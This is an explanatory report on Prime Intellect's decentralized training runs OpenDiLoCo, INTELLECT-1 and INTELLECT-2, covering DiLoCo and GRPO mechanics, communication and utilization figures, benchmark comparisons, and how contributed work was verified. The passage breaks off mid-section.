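# Prime Intellect's case that decentralized training can rival frontier labs: OpenDiLoCo, INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2

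## What Prime Intellect set out to show

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines that are in different places, have different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect, a company that Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann announced in April 2024, is one of a few firms that have tried it with large language models. Between July 2024 and May 2025, the company published three training runs of increasing size: OpenDiLoCo, with a model of up to 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion, and INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion. It presented them as steps toward a pool of scattered hardware that could compete with the biggest AI laboratories and their frontier models (the most capable at a given time).

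Hagemann had worked on training large models at Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer. Weisser had led AI work at Molecule and helped start VitaDAO, a "decentralized science" collective. Cryptocurrency shaped the early company. Two crypto investment firms, Distributed Global and CoinFund, led its first funding round of $5.5 million, and the last step in its published plan was a crypto protocol.

At the launch on April 22, Prime Intellect (2024) set out that plan in four steps. It would gather computing power from many suppliers into one marketplace, write software for training across scattered machines, use both to train open models, and launch a protocol through which contributors of hardware, money and code would own the models together.

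The marketplace, where customers rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, came first. A test version existed at the launch, and Prime Intellect (2024) opened it to everyone on July 1, 2024, with 12 cloud providers connected. The training software followed ten days later with Prime Intellect's *OpenDiLoCo* (2024). The company's first large language model, INTELLECT-1, trained from October 10 to November 22, 2024. Prime Intellect had not yet released the protocol for shared ownership when Founders Fund led a second round of $15 million in February 2025, which took total funding above $20 million. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025), a report from the crypto press, nonetheless described the company as a builder of a peer-to-peer protocol for computation and intelligence.

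### Why training normally happens in one data center

At each training step, a model processes a batch of data, and the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for every parameter. A modern language model needs a trillion or more pieces of text, which one GPU would take far too long to process, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, each machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. The machines exchange gradients until they all have the same average, and then each updates its copy. This exchange, called an all-reduce, keeps the copies identical.

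Decentralized training is difficult because the machines must exchange so much data. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the traffic grows with the model. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) gives a small example. A model with 1 billion parameters produces a gradient of 2 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which takes at least 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s). This transfer happens at every step, and expensive chips sit idle until it finishes.

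Other ways to divide the work suit the internet even less. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several GPUs, which must communicate at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers and passes intermediate results from one GPU to the next, so network delays slow training. Prime Intellect therefore kept to data parallelism between sites, which requires each contributed machine, or node, to hold the whole model, its gradients and the optimizer's records. In INTELLECT-1 a node was a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and Hagemann later said that the largest model the company could then fit on one node had around 10 billion parameters.

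Inside a data center, the all-reduce is quick because the cables are fast. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists speeds of up to 3.2 terabits per second between nodes on data centers' specialized networks. The project's own nodes had between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second, which is 800 to 6,400 times less.

The effect of that gap can be estimated for a model of INTELLECT-1's size, which has 10 billion parameters. In 32-bit numbers, at four bytes each, an update would be 40 gigabytes. INTELLECT-1 used a ring all-reduce, in which each node sends data only to its neighbor. With *n* nodes, each node splits its update into *n* pieces. The pieces travel around the ring while each node adds its own numbers to them, and the finished sums then travel around again to reach every node. Each node sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the update. That factor is 1.86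 for 14 nodes, the most INTELLECT-1 had at once, and approaches 2 as the ring grows. Rounding it up to 2 gives 80 gigabytes, or 640 gigabits, per node.

Computation was fairly fast. An INTELLECT-1 node took about 38 minutes to run 100 steps, or roughly 23 seconds per step. If the nodes had exchanged updates after every step and paused computation during each exchange, the time would have been split as follows.

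| Speed of the link | Time to exchange one update | Share of time left for training |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 Gb/s (data center) | 0.2 seconds | 99% |
| 4 Gb/s (INTELLECT-1's best) | 160 seconds | 13% |
| 0.5 Gb/s (INTELLECT-1's worst) | 1,280 seconds | 2% |

The slowest link in a ring delays every node, so the bottom row matters most. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts the exchange time by a factor of four, to 40 seconds on the best link and 320 on the worst, but both are still longer than the step itself. So the nodes also have to communicate less often. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, does this by letting nodes train alone for many steps and then averaging how far their weights have moved. Prime Intellect built its first two runs on it.

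### The argument from concentrated compute

A data center is much better for training a model than computers connected over the internet. Jaghouar and colleagues gave Prime Intellect's fullest explanation of why anyone should want to train over the internet anyway at the end of their report on INTELLECT-1.

Prime Intellect's case began with the concern that computing power and research ability gather in a small number of companies and states as competitive models become more expensive to train. Jaghouar and colleagues granted that centralization makes coordination easier and work more efficient. But they objected that it also concentrates power in a few points of control and increases the risk that somebody captures or misuses what the models can do. This is a political premise that no training run could confirm or refute.

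They called open-source AI the best existing counterweight to closed laboratories. In their view, it had contributed to nearly every technical part of the field but had never assembled enough compute to match the largest labs, which it would need to do to train competitive frontier models. Prime Intellect had already written in April 2024 that closed developers were building clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and that the open-source community would have to learn to train on thousands of smaller clusters around the world.

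This step is weaker than it looks, because even if a frontier model needs compute, that compute may not have to come from a pool. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with freely downloadable weights that it had trained in a centralized way. Weisser himself soon argued that R1 had closed the gap between open and closed models. If so, the gap closed without decentralized training. A pool would still offer a say in what gets trained, which DeepSeek's users lack, but that is a narrower case than the original one.

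Prime Intellect also had to show that a pool of compute could be large enough. It pointed to unused capacity. When it opened its marketplace, it estimated that high-end GPUs sat idle 20 to 50 percent of the time or more, and it found that an hour on an H100 cost anywhere from $1.20 to $18, a sign that buyers and sellers were not finding each other. It also argued that even the largest companies were running out of room at single sites. Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, quoted Weisser on Google's Gemini, which Google had trained across several data centers: "There's not enough compute in one place." Prime Intellect estimated that the training had taken about 18 clusters of some 4,000 chips each, based on a rumored total of 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a training run's size) and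 an assumed 100 days of training at 60 percent efficiency.

Gemini is good evidence that a frontier training run can span several buildings, but it doesn't fully support Weisser's argument. As Prime Intellect acknowledged, Google owned the buildings and the very fast network between them. Decentralized training is difficult because it has to work without such a network.

The last premise comes from Bitcoin, whose network pays people to run computers that secure the currency. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, it grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts of hardware in 12 years. They said Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, reached a similar scale before it switched to a system that needs little computation. People added machines to both networks because they were paid to, without a central plan or a single budget. Jaghouar and colleagues inferred that, with suitable incentives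 and technology, community-pooled training "could potentially exceed the compute capacity of any centralized training facilities."

INTELLECT-1 addressed only one of that sentence's two conditions, the technology. Its 30 hardware contributors were sponsors. Weisser said a few months later that everyone had so far contributed in kind and that they were more like friends of the project. Prime Intellect had not yet tried paying anyone to train a model, so it had not tested whether Bitcoin's example of payment applied to training.

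### What the founders said in February 2025

The most candid account of the project from this period is *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an interview with both founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in early February 2025. Weisser talked mostly about politics and the long run, and Hagemann about what did and did not work.

Weisser said that the goal was to make intelligence and compute "too cheap to meter" and open to everyone. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive within about a decade, and that the biggest risk was a few nation states and technology giants controlling it completely. He compared the marketplace to Airbnb because it lists other people's hardware instead of buying billions of dollars' worth of its own. He wanted the protocol to be run like Ethereum, as a public utility looked after by a nonprofit foundation, with the company as one contributor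 among many. Asked whether there would be a token that people could earn and resell, he said that things were heading in that direction but gave no date. He also concluded that governments could not sensibly regulate AI by controlling compute once training could happen anywhere.

Hagemann was more cautious. He said DiLoCo's success was an empirical result and that the method worked less well early in training. As a small startup, Prime Intellect could not afford to train a second model of INTELLECT-1's size in the normal way on the same data, so it had no baseline for comparison. In the company's tests, the method had scaled well to about 16 workers. Beyond that, adding workers brought diminishing returns because averaging too many separately trained copies weakens the useful signal. He thought a truly distributed run would need hundreds or thousands of workers. The method also still required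 too much communication for a model of 100 billion parameters. He was willing to accept some loss of efficiency because spare computing power is cheaper than a reserved cluster, but the aim was to match centralized training.

He also qualified the idea that anybody could join. People might one day generate training data on home computers, but training itself required full servers of data-center GPUs because of how much memory it used. That leaves many potential contributors, though far fewer than could have joined Bitcoin at its start, when a personal computer was enough.

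Both founders saw a way forward in reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind R1, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards its answers receive. Most of the work is generating answers, which Hagemann said can take minutes or even hours for each update of the model. The machines that generate answers need little communication with one another. Weisser called the approach perfect for a decentralized setting and thought it might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without models of trillions of parameters. He conceded that decentralized training would always involve some trade-offs.

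### From "open source AGI" to a reasoning model

Prime Intellect's stated goal changed along with its method. When the INTELLECT-1 run began in October 2024, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1* presented it as a step toward "open source AGI" and called for a joint effort to compete with the leading closed labs. The company planned to get there by scaling from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion and then further. After finishing the run, it wrote in Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* that its framework was a foundation for AI development "that can rival centralized training facilities," and that it would scale to frontier model sizes next.

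Prime Intellect launched its next and larger model, INTELLECT-2, in April 2025. Instead of training it from scratch, the company started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added reinforcement learning on contributed GPUs. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* describes the aim as a state-of-the-art reasoning model whose users can set how long it thinks. The company wrote there that the new kind of training gave decentralized methods the possibility of state-of-the-art performance "for the first time," which implies that the earlier runs had no such possibility. Prime Intellect had not given up on AGI, and the launch post still closed with a hope for open superintelligence, but the run itself now had a target that a benchmark could check. Clark (2025), who covered the launch in his newsletter Import AI, counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and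 northern Europe.

"Rival" has meant at least three things in all this, and a success in one sense is easily taken for a success in another.

Rivaling frontier labs can mean equal efficiency at the same scale, where GPUs in scattered locations train a model about as well, per unit of computation, as the same number of GPUs in one building. This was Hagemann's aim, and Prime Intellect went further in *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), writing that INTELLECT-1 had proved it. Testing the claim requires measuring how much of the time the chips spend training and how much the model learns in that time. Prime Intellect recorded the first for INTELLECT-1, but the second requires the baseline that Hagemann said the company could not afford.

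Matching frontier labs in total compute is much harder, and the Bitcoin argument requires it. A pool could be perfectly efficient and still be tiny. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the largest decentralized runs, including INTELLECT-1, at about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

Users care most about equal capability, meaning that the finished model does as well as the best ones on the same tasks. A small pool can reach this with less training of its own if it starts from a model that someone else has already trained at great expense. INTELLECT-2 started from a model trained by Alibaba, so any high score it earned would be due in large part to the work done in Alibaba's data centers.

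## OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1: pretraining over the internet

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Prime Intellect used DiLoCo for pretraining in both OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1. INTELLECT-1 was by far the larger run, but OpenDiLoCo provides more evidence about the method's drawbacks because it was the only one of the two in which the company also trained the same models in the ordinary way.

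### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo uses two optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes in a model's weights. The inner optimizer runs on each machine at every step, and the outer one runs across all the machines only once every few hundred steps. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes training as a series of rounds.

At the start of round *t*, each of *k* workers (machines or clusters that hold a full copy of the model) has the same weights, θₜ₋₁. Worker *i* takes *H* training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others, and ends with weights θₜ,ᵢ. The inner optimizer, which makes these local updates, is AdamW. It is the usual choice for language models and scales each weight's update based on that weight's recent gradients. DeepMind set *H* to 500 in most experiments.

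Each worker then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, which the outer optimizer treats as a gradient even though it contains the net effect of *H* steps. The workers average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce, the only communication in the round:

Δₜ = (1/*k*) × Σᵢ (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ,ᵢ)

Finally, the outer optimizer updates the old weights. DeepMind chose Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum of past movement, *v*, and pushes the weights further when successive rounds agree on a direction. With DeepMind's learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, the usual form of the update is:

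*v*ₜ = 0.9 *v*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − 0.7 × (Δₜ + 0.9 *v*ₜ)

Suppose that one weight starts at 1.00 and that two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. In the first round *v* is also 0.08, so the new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.894. Plain averaging, an older method called federated averaging, would have given 0.92, but Douillard and colleagues found that it performed poorly here.

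A larger *H* reduces communication but lets the copies drift further apart before the workers average them. The drift was mild in DeepMind's tests, where going from 50 local steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words).

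DeepMind's main result was for a model of 150 million parameters trained on eight workers. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation. Both runs started from a model that DeepMind had already trained normally for 24,000 steps. A single worker that used the same total computation but took eight times as many steps did better than either, at 14.72. DiLoCo was faster than that run, but Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that it used data and computation less efficiently.

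### What OpenDiLoCo measured

Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with a similar model of 150 million parameters, but trained it from scratch for 88,000 steps. It then tried a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four workers for 44,000 steps. At each size it also trained the model on a single worker's share of the data, and by ordinary data parallelism with as much data and computation as DiLoCo used. These were the final perplexities:

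| Model and DiLoCo setting | One worker's share | Data parallelism | DiLoCo | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million, 8 workers, sharing every 500 steps | 16.17 | 13.68 | 13.73 | 98% |
| 1.1 billion, 4 workers, sharing every 125 steps | 11.85 | 10.52 | 10.76 | 82% |
| 1.1 billion, 4 workers, sharing every 500 steps | 11.85 | 10.52 | 11.14 | 53% |

The last column compares how much DiLoCo and data parallelism each improved on one worker's share. At 150 million parameters the two methods nearly tied. The measured values put DiLoCo slightly behind, although a chart caption in the paper puts it ahead. At 1.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo achieved just over half of data parallelism's improvement when the workers shared updates every 500 steps.

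Prime Intellect attributed the larger model's weaker result to the schedule of exchanges between workers. The larger model used batches four times as large, so 500 steps covered four times as much text between exchanges. Exchanging every 125 steps restored the original amount of text and closed much of the gap, but not all of it. The experiment does not show whether the remaining gap comes from the size of the model, because the larger run also had half as many steps and DiLoCo improves late in training. On the small model, DiLoCo with eight workers matched data parallelism only at the very end of the 88,000 steps. If the company had stopped at 44,000, its model would have been much worse than one trained by data parallelism with the same computation. Extra workers do not speed up the early phase of DiLoCo training as they do in data parallelism.

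Prime Intellect also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model over real internet links, using four servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware connected at 127 to 935 megabits per second. The servers trained for about 67.5 minutes at a time and then spent 300 seconds exchanging updates, or 6.9 percent of the total time. The company reported compute utilization (the share of time that machines spend training rather than communicating) of 90 to 95 percent.

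But this run shared updates every 500 steps, the setting that did worse in the controlled comparison. At 125 steps, the servers would have trained for only about 17 minutes between exchanges. If each exchange still took 300 seconds, communication would have taken up 23 percent of the time. Prime Intellect's best utilization and best perplexity at this size therefore came from different settings.

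Prime Intellect summarized the work in two different ways. The full paper's abstract presents the 1.1-billion-parameter experiment as "demonstrating its effectiveness for billion parameter models." In the abstract for a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, the company wrote that DiLoCo could work in specific scenarios but was "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for data parallelism, because it was less compute-efficient over fewer steps. The workshop abstract summarizes the measurements better, and Prime Intellect concedes the same point for eight workers in the full paper's conclusion.

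### INTELLECT-1 and its 400-fold saving

INTELLECT-1 was about nine times larger than the biggest OpenDiLoCo model and copied the design of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with extra layers. It trained for 42 days on 1 trillion tokens, more than half of them from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Thirty contributors in five countries provided the computing power. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, with a total of 112 H100 GPUs, across North America, Europe and Asia.

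Jaghouar and colleagues chose a cautious schedule, with an exchange after every 100 local steps, which cut communication by a factor of 100. Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cut it by another factor of four, giving the 400-fold reduction that Prime Intellect advertised. The baseline is data parallelism that sends 32-bit gradients at every step. Many systems send 16-bit gradients, and against those the saving would be 200-fold.

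Eight bits can represent only 256 values. For each block of weights, the software took the range within six standard deviations of the mean pseudo-gradient, divided it into 256 equal intervals, and sent each value's interval number instead of the value itself. It converted the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them, so that rounding errors wouldn't build up as the sums traveled around the ring of nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues argued that rounding changes in the weights is safer than rounding the weights themselves. In smaller experiments before the run, Prime Intellect had seen no effect from the rounding on the loss, the prediction error that training reduces.

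The order of the nodes also mattered, because the slowest link in a ring limits the speed of the whole ring. Connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the speed between every pair of nodes and looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible.

### How much of the time the nodes spent training

A round of 100 local steps took 38 minutes, or 2,280 seconds, wherever the nodes were. The exchange afterward took a median of 469 seconds when the nodes spanned all three continents. Utilization was therefore 2,280 / (2,280 + 469), or 83 percent. Jaghouar and colleagues reported the following medians:

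| Location of nodes | Time to exchange updates | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

These are good results for links hundreds or thousands of times slower than a data center's, but they are well short of the 98 percent utilization and exchanges of under a minute that Prime Intellect announced when the run began.

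Jaghouar and colleagues gave inconsistent figures for communication time. In one passage they wrote that it took 2 to 10 percent of training time, but their medians imply 4 percent within the United States and 17 percent globally. In the same passage they put a global exchange at 10 minutes, which would be 21 percent. Their introduction has a range of "1 to 7 minutes," although the global median was nearly eight. The table of medians is the most precise source, and the headline figure of 83 percent follows from it.

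The 83 percent figure leaves out interruptions, which a rough calculation suggests took a lot of time. The last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls, began at step 74,700, around 80 percent of the way through, so the whole run would have had about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At the global pace, 930 rounds take about 30 days, with less than 25 spent training. The run lasted 42 days, so the nodes may have spent under 60 percent of that time on steps that counted.

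### Nodes that joined, left or failed

Some of the missing time went to adding new nodes. A node that joins mid-run needs the current weights and optimizer state, which took 30 to 60 minutes to download from another node. Prime Intellect originally planned to have the other nodes keep training during the download, while the new node skipped the local steps of its first round and contributed a pseudo-gradient of zero. This worked, but the new nodes' loss rose briefly when they started training, so the company paused every node during the download instead. Nodes joined only every few days, so the pauses can explain only a small part of the gap.

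Departures were simpler to handle. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the remaining nodes retried without it. This was possible because data parallelism keeps a full copy of the model on every node, so losing one node doesn't lose any part of the model.

The system could handle the loss of a single node, but at one point 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together. Jaghouar and colleagues found that losing so many at once could destabilize training, and they went back to a saved checkpoint. In DeepMind's earlier simulations, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent when each worker had a 50 percent chance of failing to share its update in any round, but those workers kept training and could share their progress later. INTELLECT-1 lost the four nodes entirely, and a pool of volunteers would presumably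 have to expect such losses.

### Who could contribute

Prime Intellect invited "anyone" to contribute when it launched the run, but its instructions for contributors, *Rent & Contribute Compute*, told them to rent a server with eight H100s on the company's own marketplace and start it with a ready-made INTELLECT-1 software package. The option to contribute one's own hardware was marked "Coming soon." The Tom's Guide article *Is this the future of AI?*, published early in the run, put the rental price at around $20 an hour. That is probably for the whole server, in which case renting one for all 42 days would have cost about $20,000.

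Individuals who joined this way paid for machines in commercial data centers. Larger sponsors also took part, including the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and Prime Intellect listed itself among the contributors. *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* (Atkins, Goddard and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arcee gave 8,200 GPU-hours. One eight-GPU node uses about that much in 42 days.

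This arrangement spared Prime Intellect the hard problem of screening contributions from untrusted workers. DiLoCo averages whatever the workers send, so a faulty or malicious pseudo-gradient would go straight into the shared model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) called INTELLECT-1 "permissioned" and grouped it with projects that accept only approved participants. They were making a competing claim, that they had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with open admission, but they also had to build a validator, which INTELLECT-1 lacked, to score contributions and choose which ones to include in each average. INTELLECT-1 is evidence that scattered servers can train a model together when one company controls the software and admission, but it did not test whether this works with unvetted participants.

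### The benchmarks and the missing baseline

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with centrally trained models of similar size. The closest matches are two of Meta's original LLaMA models from 2023, also trained on 1 trillion tokens. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (likely endings) | GSM8K (school math) |
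|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 52.1 | 72.3 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 50.4 | 78.2 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 54.1 | 78.6 | 13.5 |

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, about halfway between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, but it scored only slightly above LLaMA-7B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and below it on HellaSwag and GSM8K. Lidin and colleagues later retested INTELLECT-1 without giving it worked examples, and it trailed LLaMA-2-7B on all seven benchmarks. The gap was widest on MMLU, at 32.7 against 41.7. LLaMA-2-7B was trained on twice as much text, so some gap was likely whatever training method Prime Intellect used. Atkins and colleagues, who worked on INTELLECT-1, put it about a year behind the best models of its size.

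Jaghouar and colleagues took the scores as "strong evidence that our DiLoCo approach effectively scales to the 10B model size." DiLoCo did produce a working model at that size, and the training loss fell steadily throughout the run. But the scores can't show how much DiLoCo hurt the model's performance, if at all, because INTELLECT-1 also differs from the LLaMA models in its training data and design, which could raise or lower a score. For example, training on text chosen for its educational content probably helps with exam questions and could hide any harm from infrequent averaging.

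Measuring that loss would require training a second 10-billion-parameter model on the same data in a single data center, and Jaghouar and colleagues did not report doing so. The 83 percent figure therefore covers only the time the chips spent training. If DiLoCo needed, for example, 20 percent more computation to reach the same loss, the effective rate would drop from 83 percent to 69 percent.

OpenDiLoCo's controlled results can't establish how INTELLECT-1 compares with traditional data parallelism, because too much changed between the runs. INTELLECT-1's nodes each processed about 105 million tokens between exchanges, compared with 262 million in the better of the two 1.1-billion-parameter runs, and more frequent averaging should have helped. But INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 workers instead of four, and DiLoCo tends to lose efficiency as workers are added. Although it had not run the comparison,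 Prime Intellect claimed "comparable performance at the 10B scale" to traditional data parallelism when it released the model.

### What post-training added

Prime Intellect also released a chat version, INTELLECT-1-Instruct, which raised the MMLU score from 37.5 to 49.9 and the score on GSM8K, a math test, from 8.1 to 38.6. Its GSM8K score was slightly higher than that of LLaMA-2-13B's chat version. These gains came from post-training with Arcee AI after the decentralized run. The partners trained the model on example conversations and on preferences between answers, then merged the best resulting versions.

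They also used distillation, training INTELLECT-1 to imitate Llama-3.1-405B, a larger model that Meta had trained centrally with far more computation. Arcee had recorded the scores Llama assigned to possible next tokens, and INTELLECT-1 could learn from them directly because both models divided text into tokens the same way. Atkins and colleagues wrote that post-training was where INTELLECT-1 "gained its edge over the competition." The chat model's benchmark scores therefore partly reflect Meta's centralized training, and the base model's lower scores are the fairer measure of what the scattered nodes achieved.

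## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on contributed GPUs

In INTELLECT-2, contributors' GPUs generated answers, and a central cluster trained a single copy of the model on them. In OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1, contributors' machines had trained their own copies of the model, which DiLoCo synchronized. The INTELLECT-2 experiments took two weeks, and Prime Intellect published the model on May 11, 2025, with *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025).

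### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, called rollouts. No rollout depends on another, so the machines that generate them don't need to communicate with each other. Each machine downloads the weights and sends back text, which is far smaller than a gradient.

Generating text also takes less memory than training, because a machine needs to hold little more than the weights. At two bytes each, 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes. Prime Intellect told contributors that four RTX 3090s, gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, would be enough.

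Because each training step changes the weights, synchronous reinforcement learning stops generation after every step until the new weights arrive, which over the internet would mean long waits. In the asynchronous version, machines keep generating with old weights until the new ones arrive. Asynchronous training is useful inside data centers too. Meta used a one-step delay for Llama 4, and *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) later described asynchronous training on a single cluster of 512 GPUs.

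The drawback is that the model learns from answers written by an older version of itself. Prime Intellect argued that this does little harm, because a slightly outdated model still produces reasoning that earns rewards. It tested the idea by repeating DeepScaleR, a published reinforcement learning run, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different delays. With delays of up to four steps, rewards rose just as they did in the synchronous run.

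That is the project's only direct comparison between delayed and undelayed training. The test model was about a twentieth the size of INTELLECT-2 and was limited to 2,048 tokens, while INTELLECT-2 could use 32,000. Prime Intellect chose a two-step delay for INTELLECT-2 and wrote that longer delays needed more study.

Later work suggests that old answers can harm training in some settings. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), controlling the age of answers improved learning on math problems, compared with asynchronous training that accepted every answer. Answers also age after they are finished, while they wait for the trainer. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) reports that some kinds of training, such as distillation on a model's own answers, tolerate little delay.

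### One training step

Prime Intellect wrote a new framework, PRIME-RL, which runs training and generation as separate programs that exchange only files. A step begins when the training cluster has new weights to send out.

A program called SHARDCAST cuts the 62-gigabyte file into pieces and passes them to relay servers. Contributors start downloading before the relays have the whole file. Each machine chooses among the relays at random, favoring those that have been fast and reliable. Choosing at random keeps the machines from all crowding onto the fastest relay. Each machine then checks the assembled file against a fingerprint from the training cluster. If the two don't match, the machine waits for the next version, because a second download would probably arrive too late to be useful.

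The broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. INTELLECT-1's exchanges across three continents took around eight minutes, but its nodes stopped training while they waited. In INTELLECT-2, both the cluster and the contributors could keep working during the broadcast.

The contributors then generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers per step. The problems came from a set of 285,000, with 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in programming. To remove easy ones, Prime Intellect had a smaller model try each problem eight times and kept those it solved no more than 75 percent of the time. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Code had to pass every test to earn the reward, which made memorizing a few test cases less worthwhile.

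Prime Intellect reported timings for two main runs, one with target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens per answer and one with 2,000 to 10,000:

| Stage | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out the weights | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Collecting a full batch of checked answers | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Total delay | 36 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Time the cluster needed for two training steps | 44 minutes | 42 minutes |

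The last two rows show why Prime Intellect chose a two-step delay. By the time a batch came back, the cluster had done about two more steps on earlier batches. Prime Intellect called the overlap nearly perfect but gave no utilization figure to compare with INTELLECT-1's 83 percent. The overlap may have been less complete in the longer run, where the cluster used up a batch every 21 minutes. If contributors needed all 29 minutes for every batch, the cluster would have had to wait for them unless they worked on several batches at once.

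### Checking the contributors' work

Unlike INTELLECT-1, which admitted only approved nodes, INTELLECT-2 was meant to be open to anyone, so the company needed protection against contributors who might, for example, run a smaller model to save money. Its main defense was TOPLOC, a method Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had designed to check which model produced a text.

For each token, a language model's last layer computes a list of several thousand numbers. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC compresses the 128 largest of them into a 258-byte record. A trusted validator later runs the same text through the correct model and compares the results. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so TOPLOC uses the largest values, where rounding matters least.

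Prime Intellect reported that checking text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. A model has to write one token at a time, but a validator already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass. Validators saved more time by checking only a random sample of the submissions. Making the records slowed the contributors' machines by about 1 percent.

TOPLOC made no errors in tests by Ong and colleagues, who accepted a record if no more than 38 of its 128 values had the wrong order of magnitude. When both sides ran the same model on different hardware or software, at most 28 values were wrong. At least 67 were wrong when somebody had secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 when somebody had used a different model.

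This check has a known loophole. A contributor could write the answer with a model that needs less compute, then run the text through the correct model to produce a valid record. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also looked at how likely the correct model was to choose each token, since text from another model contains too many unlikely choices. Other checks caught answers that stopped too early. A formula assigned problems to each machine so that contributors couldn't pick the easy ones. If a file failed, the system penalized the machine that sent it and removed that machine from the pool.

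Prime Intellect's checks on contributors left two gaps. Ong and colleagues warned that TOPLOC has trouble detecting slight changes from further training, which is how successive versions of INTELLECT-2 differed. A contributor who skipped a download and used the previous weights might therefore have passed. The contributors' machines also graded the answers, and the only check on rewards that Prime Intellect described was that they fell within an allowed range. A wrong answer marked as correct would pass that check. The company did not report how many files its validators rejected or whether anybody tried to cheat, so the run provides little evidence of how the system would cope with a determined attacker.

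### How the model learned from the answers

INTELLECT-2 was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had used for R1. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem. The answer's advantage, *A*, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided in the usual version by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Prime Intellect discarded these groups and had contributors keep generating until the batch was full.

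GRPO also limits how far the model moves in one step. Let *r* be a token's probability under the weights being updated, divided by its probability at the start of the step. For each token, GRPO tries to increase this quantity:

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

In INTELLECT-2, the clip function kept *r* between 0.8 and 1.2 (ε = 0.2). For a good answer, the objective stops increasing once *r* passes 1.2. For a bad answer, the minimum is the more negative value, which has no lower limit. If a token in a wrong answer has become 100 times more likely, it contributes 100 × −0.58, or −58, and can dominate the update.

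Prime Intellect found that such tokens were a major cause of sudden spikes that made its models collapse, particularly the larger ones. It added an upper limit, δ, which it set to 4:

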